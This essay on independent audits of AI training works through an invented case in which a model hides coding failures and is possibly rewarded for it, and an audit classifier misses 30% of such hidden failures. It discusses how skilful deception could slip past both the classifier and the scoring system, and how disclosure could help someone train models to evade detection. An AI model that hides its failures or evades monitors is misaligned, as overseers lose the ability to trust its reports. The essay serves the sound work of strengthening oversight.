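> We tested the claim that reinforcement learning between 2 March and 30 May did not score Model M higher for hiding a failure than for admitting one. We did not examine earlier or later training. We drew 3,000 attempts at random from about 10 million on coding and mathematics tasks. The company refused our request for customer-service tasks because they contain customers' data. An AI classifier searched the sample for hidden failures, and we read every attempt it flagged. The model had hidden a failure in 12 of them, and none of the 12 scored higher than admitted failures on the same task. In a separate trial we planted 100 hidden failures, and the classifier found 70. We would have rejected the claim if hidden failures had scored higher on average. One of our five team members thinks 12 cases are too few to support the claim. The company removed its scoring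 instructions from this report as a trade secret. This omission is material because the instructions are our main reason to believe that the scoring system notices hidden failures. We received no fee. The company could redact confidential information, but not our conclusion.

An outsider can now respond in several ways, such as by offering a rival explanation. The classifier missed 30 of the 100 planted failures, and a hidden failure that gets past the evaluator's classifier may well get past the company's scoring system too. The evaluator would then have found only the clumsy attempts, which earned nothing, and missed the skilful ones that were rewarded.

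The outsider can also estimate how much this matters. Twelve cases in 3,000 is 0.4%, or about 0.57% after allowing for those the classifier missed. Across 10 million attempts, that is about 57,000 hidden failures, although anything from 30,000 to 100,000 would fit the sample reasonably well. The classifier would miss about 17,000 of them. If the scoring system also missed those, training rewarded deception thousands of times. To check this, the outsider can propose that people read a random sample of high-scoring attempts that the classifier did not flag.

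The dissenting team member also has a good point. If one in five detectable hidden failures had earned a higher score, the evaluator would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing no higher scores among 12 such failures.

Other outsiders could contribute a fact or a test. Someone who had worked on the customer-service tasks might know that the scoring system received only the model's final message, so it could not have detected a hidden failure. A researcher could give the released model coding tasks that have no solution and count how often it admits that it failed. If the model often hid its failures, that wouldn't refute the claim, since it could have learned to do so elsewhere, but it would be a good reason to check the claim again.

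The third version is the full evidence. Apollo Research's proposal for independent assessments of training runs lists what an assessment can examine: saved versions of the model, its attempts during training, the training tasks, the reward signals, the example data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. With these, an outsider could reread the 12 cases, examine the scoring instructions, run a better classifier over every attempt, and look for problems the evaluator had never considered. But a competitor with the same files would learn a lot about how the company trains its models.

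An outsider who knows the gist can show that the conclusion is less certain than it sounds and name the check that would settle the matter. Someone with access to the full evidence then has to carry out that check. This works only if the evaluator, or a later one, is willing to answer serious criticism. An evaluator could promise in advance to publish its responses, much as scientific journals publish replies to criticism of a paper.

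### What if the gist leaks something?

Even a short gist can reveal things that a company or the public has good reason to keep secret. The invented example reveals that the company used about 10 million attempts, which might interest a competitor. It also reveals that the classifier misses 30% of planted failures. If the evaluator had described the 30 failures that the classifier missed, someone could have trained a model to avoid detection.

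An evaluator can often make a gist safer without making it useless, for example by writing "at least a million attempts" instead of "about 10 million". An outsider would then estimate at least 5,700 hidden failures instead of 57,000, and the rival explanation would be just as good. For tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps give invented examples, without publishing the questions themselves. It also suggests sharing more detail with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public.

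Dangerous information and commercially valuable information need different treatment. An evaluator should withhold instructions that would help someone make a weapon, even if readers want to see them. Commercial harm varies in degree, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate it. To decide what is too hazardous to publish, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation now working with Anthropic, checks the material against an existing set of requests that models should refuse, consults people from universities, civil society and government, or does both. It does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. A separate group of outside advisers would be useful for judging claims of commercial harm, though its members would need to know the industry without working for a competitor.

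Details that are harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. If evaluators publish every quarter, as GovAI recommends, a competitor could compare successive reports and work out how quickly a company is expanding its training. Broad ranges that seldom change would reduce this risk. A fixed list of items also helps, because readers can infer much less from an answer that appears in every report. If evaluators comment on a subject only when they have something to say, their silence or refusal can reveal a secret. British ministers neither confirm nor deny the use of informers for this reason.

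These remedies won't always work, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions in November. Sometimes any disclosure specific enough for an outsider to challenge will also be specific enough to do harm.

### What if the gist is too reassuring?

A detailed summary may also persuade people more than it should, because many numbers and a description of a careful procedure can make an audit look thorough. A gist could give a weak audit the kind of false legitimacy that led Macdonald to resign as a special advocate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

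A summary can be defensible and still reassure readers more than it should. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 left out the company's doubt about whether AI had already doubled the speed of its research, and readers had no reason to suspect the omission.

The proposed minimum offers some protection because it includes facts that make a weak audit easier to recognize. An evaluator who has to publish the refused requests, the missed test cases and the dissent can't easily make an incomplete search look complete. In the Anthropic case, stating what would have reversed the conclusion would have drawn attention to how close the company's estimate was to double.

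But many people will read only the headline, and companies will quote the most flattering sentence, so the evaluator should put the main limitation in the same sentence as the conclusion. In the invented example, that sentence could be: "We found no sign that training rewarded hidden failures on coding and mathematics tasks, but our method misses about 30% of them and we could not examine customer-service tasks." A company could still quote only half the sentence, but anyone could look up the original and see what it had left out.

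This only partly answers the objection, because an evaluator writes its own gist and may choose details that make its work look good. Readers can't check the gist against evidence they haven't seen. But the alternative is usually a bare conclusion, which can be just as reassuring and gives critics no details to challenge. The objection therefore supports having someone else compare the gist with the evidence, but it doesn't justify publishing less.

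### A second reviewer

If no gist is both safe and sufficient, a second reviewer could read the secret evidence. The company would have to clear this person or team to see everything the first evaluator saw. The second reviewer would argue against the conclusion, providing the opposing side that an AI audit normally lacks. In that respect, the second reviewer would be more like a special advocate than the first evaluator is.

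The reviewer could then publish short answers to a few fixed questions: whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the first evaluator left out anything important, and whether the company could safely allow a fuller gist. These answers would reveal very little about the company's technology. If the reviewer disagreed with the first evaluator, readers would at least learn that a qualified person who had seen the evidence was not convinced.

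A second reviewer should be able to discuss the evidence with the first evaluator, bring in cleared specialists and request original records, to avoid the handicaps special advocates face. A reviewer who couldn't request those records might only confirm that the first evaluator had drawn sensible conclusions from an incomplete file.

Who chooses the reviewer also matters, because a company that picked both evaluators could pick two lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or select the outsiders who do. Such a body could plausibly also appoint second reviewers. Government AI institutes could also serve as second reviewers, since the Canadian note already treats them as suitable recipients of sensitive test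 results. But a government that wants domestic AI companies to succeed may not be neutral, and a foreign institute would raise more security concerns.

Even with a second review, outsiders would still have to trust someone. A second reviewer who used the same classifier as the first, or had the same training and friends, might make the same mistakes. The company might also refuse a second review because it would add to the risk of a leak. A second review is therefore a poor substitute for a gist that outsiders can challenge, and an evaluator should use it only for the claims that need it.

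If the company allows neither a sufficient gist nor a second reviewer, the evaluator should not present the claim as an audited finding. It can report that it examined the question but can't give readers a conclusion they could test. The company would then be roughly like a minister who gives up a control order rather than reveal a source. It could keep its secret, but it could no longer tell customers and regulators that an independent evaluator had confirmed the claim.
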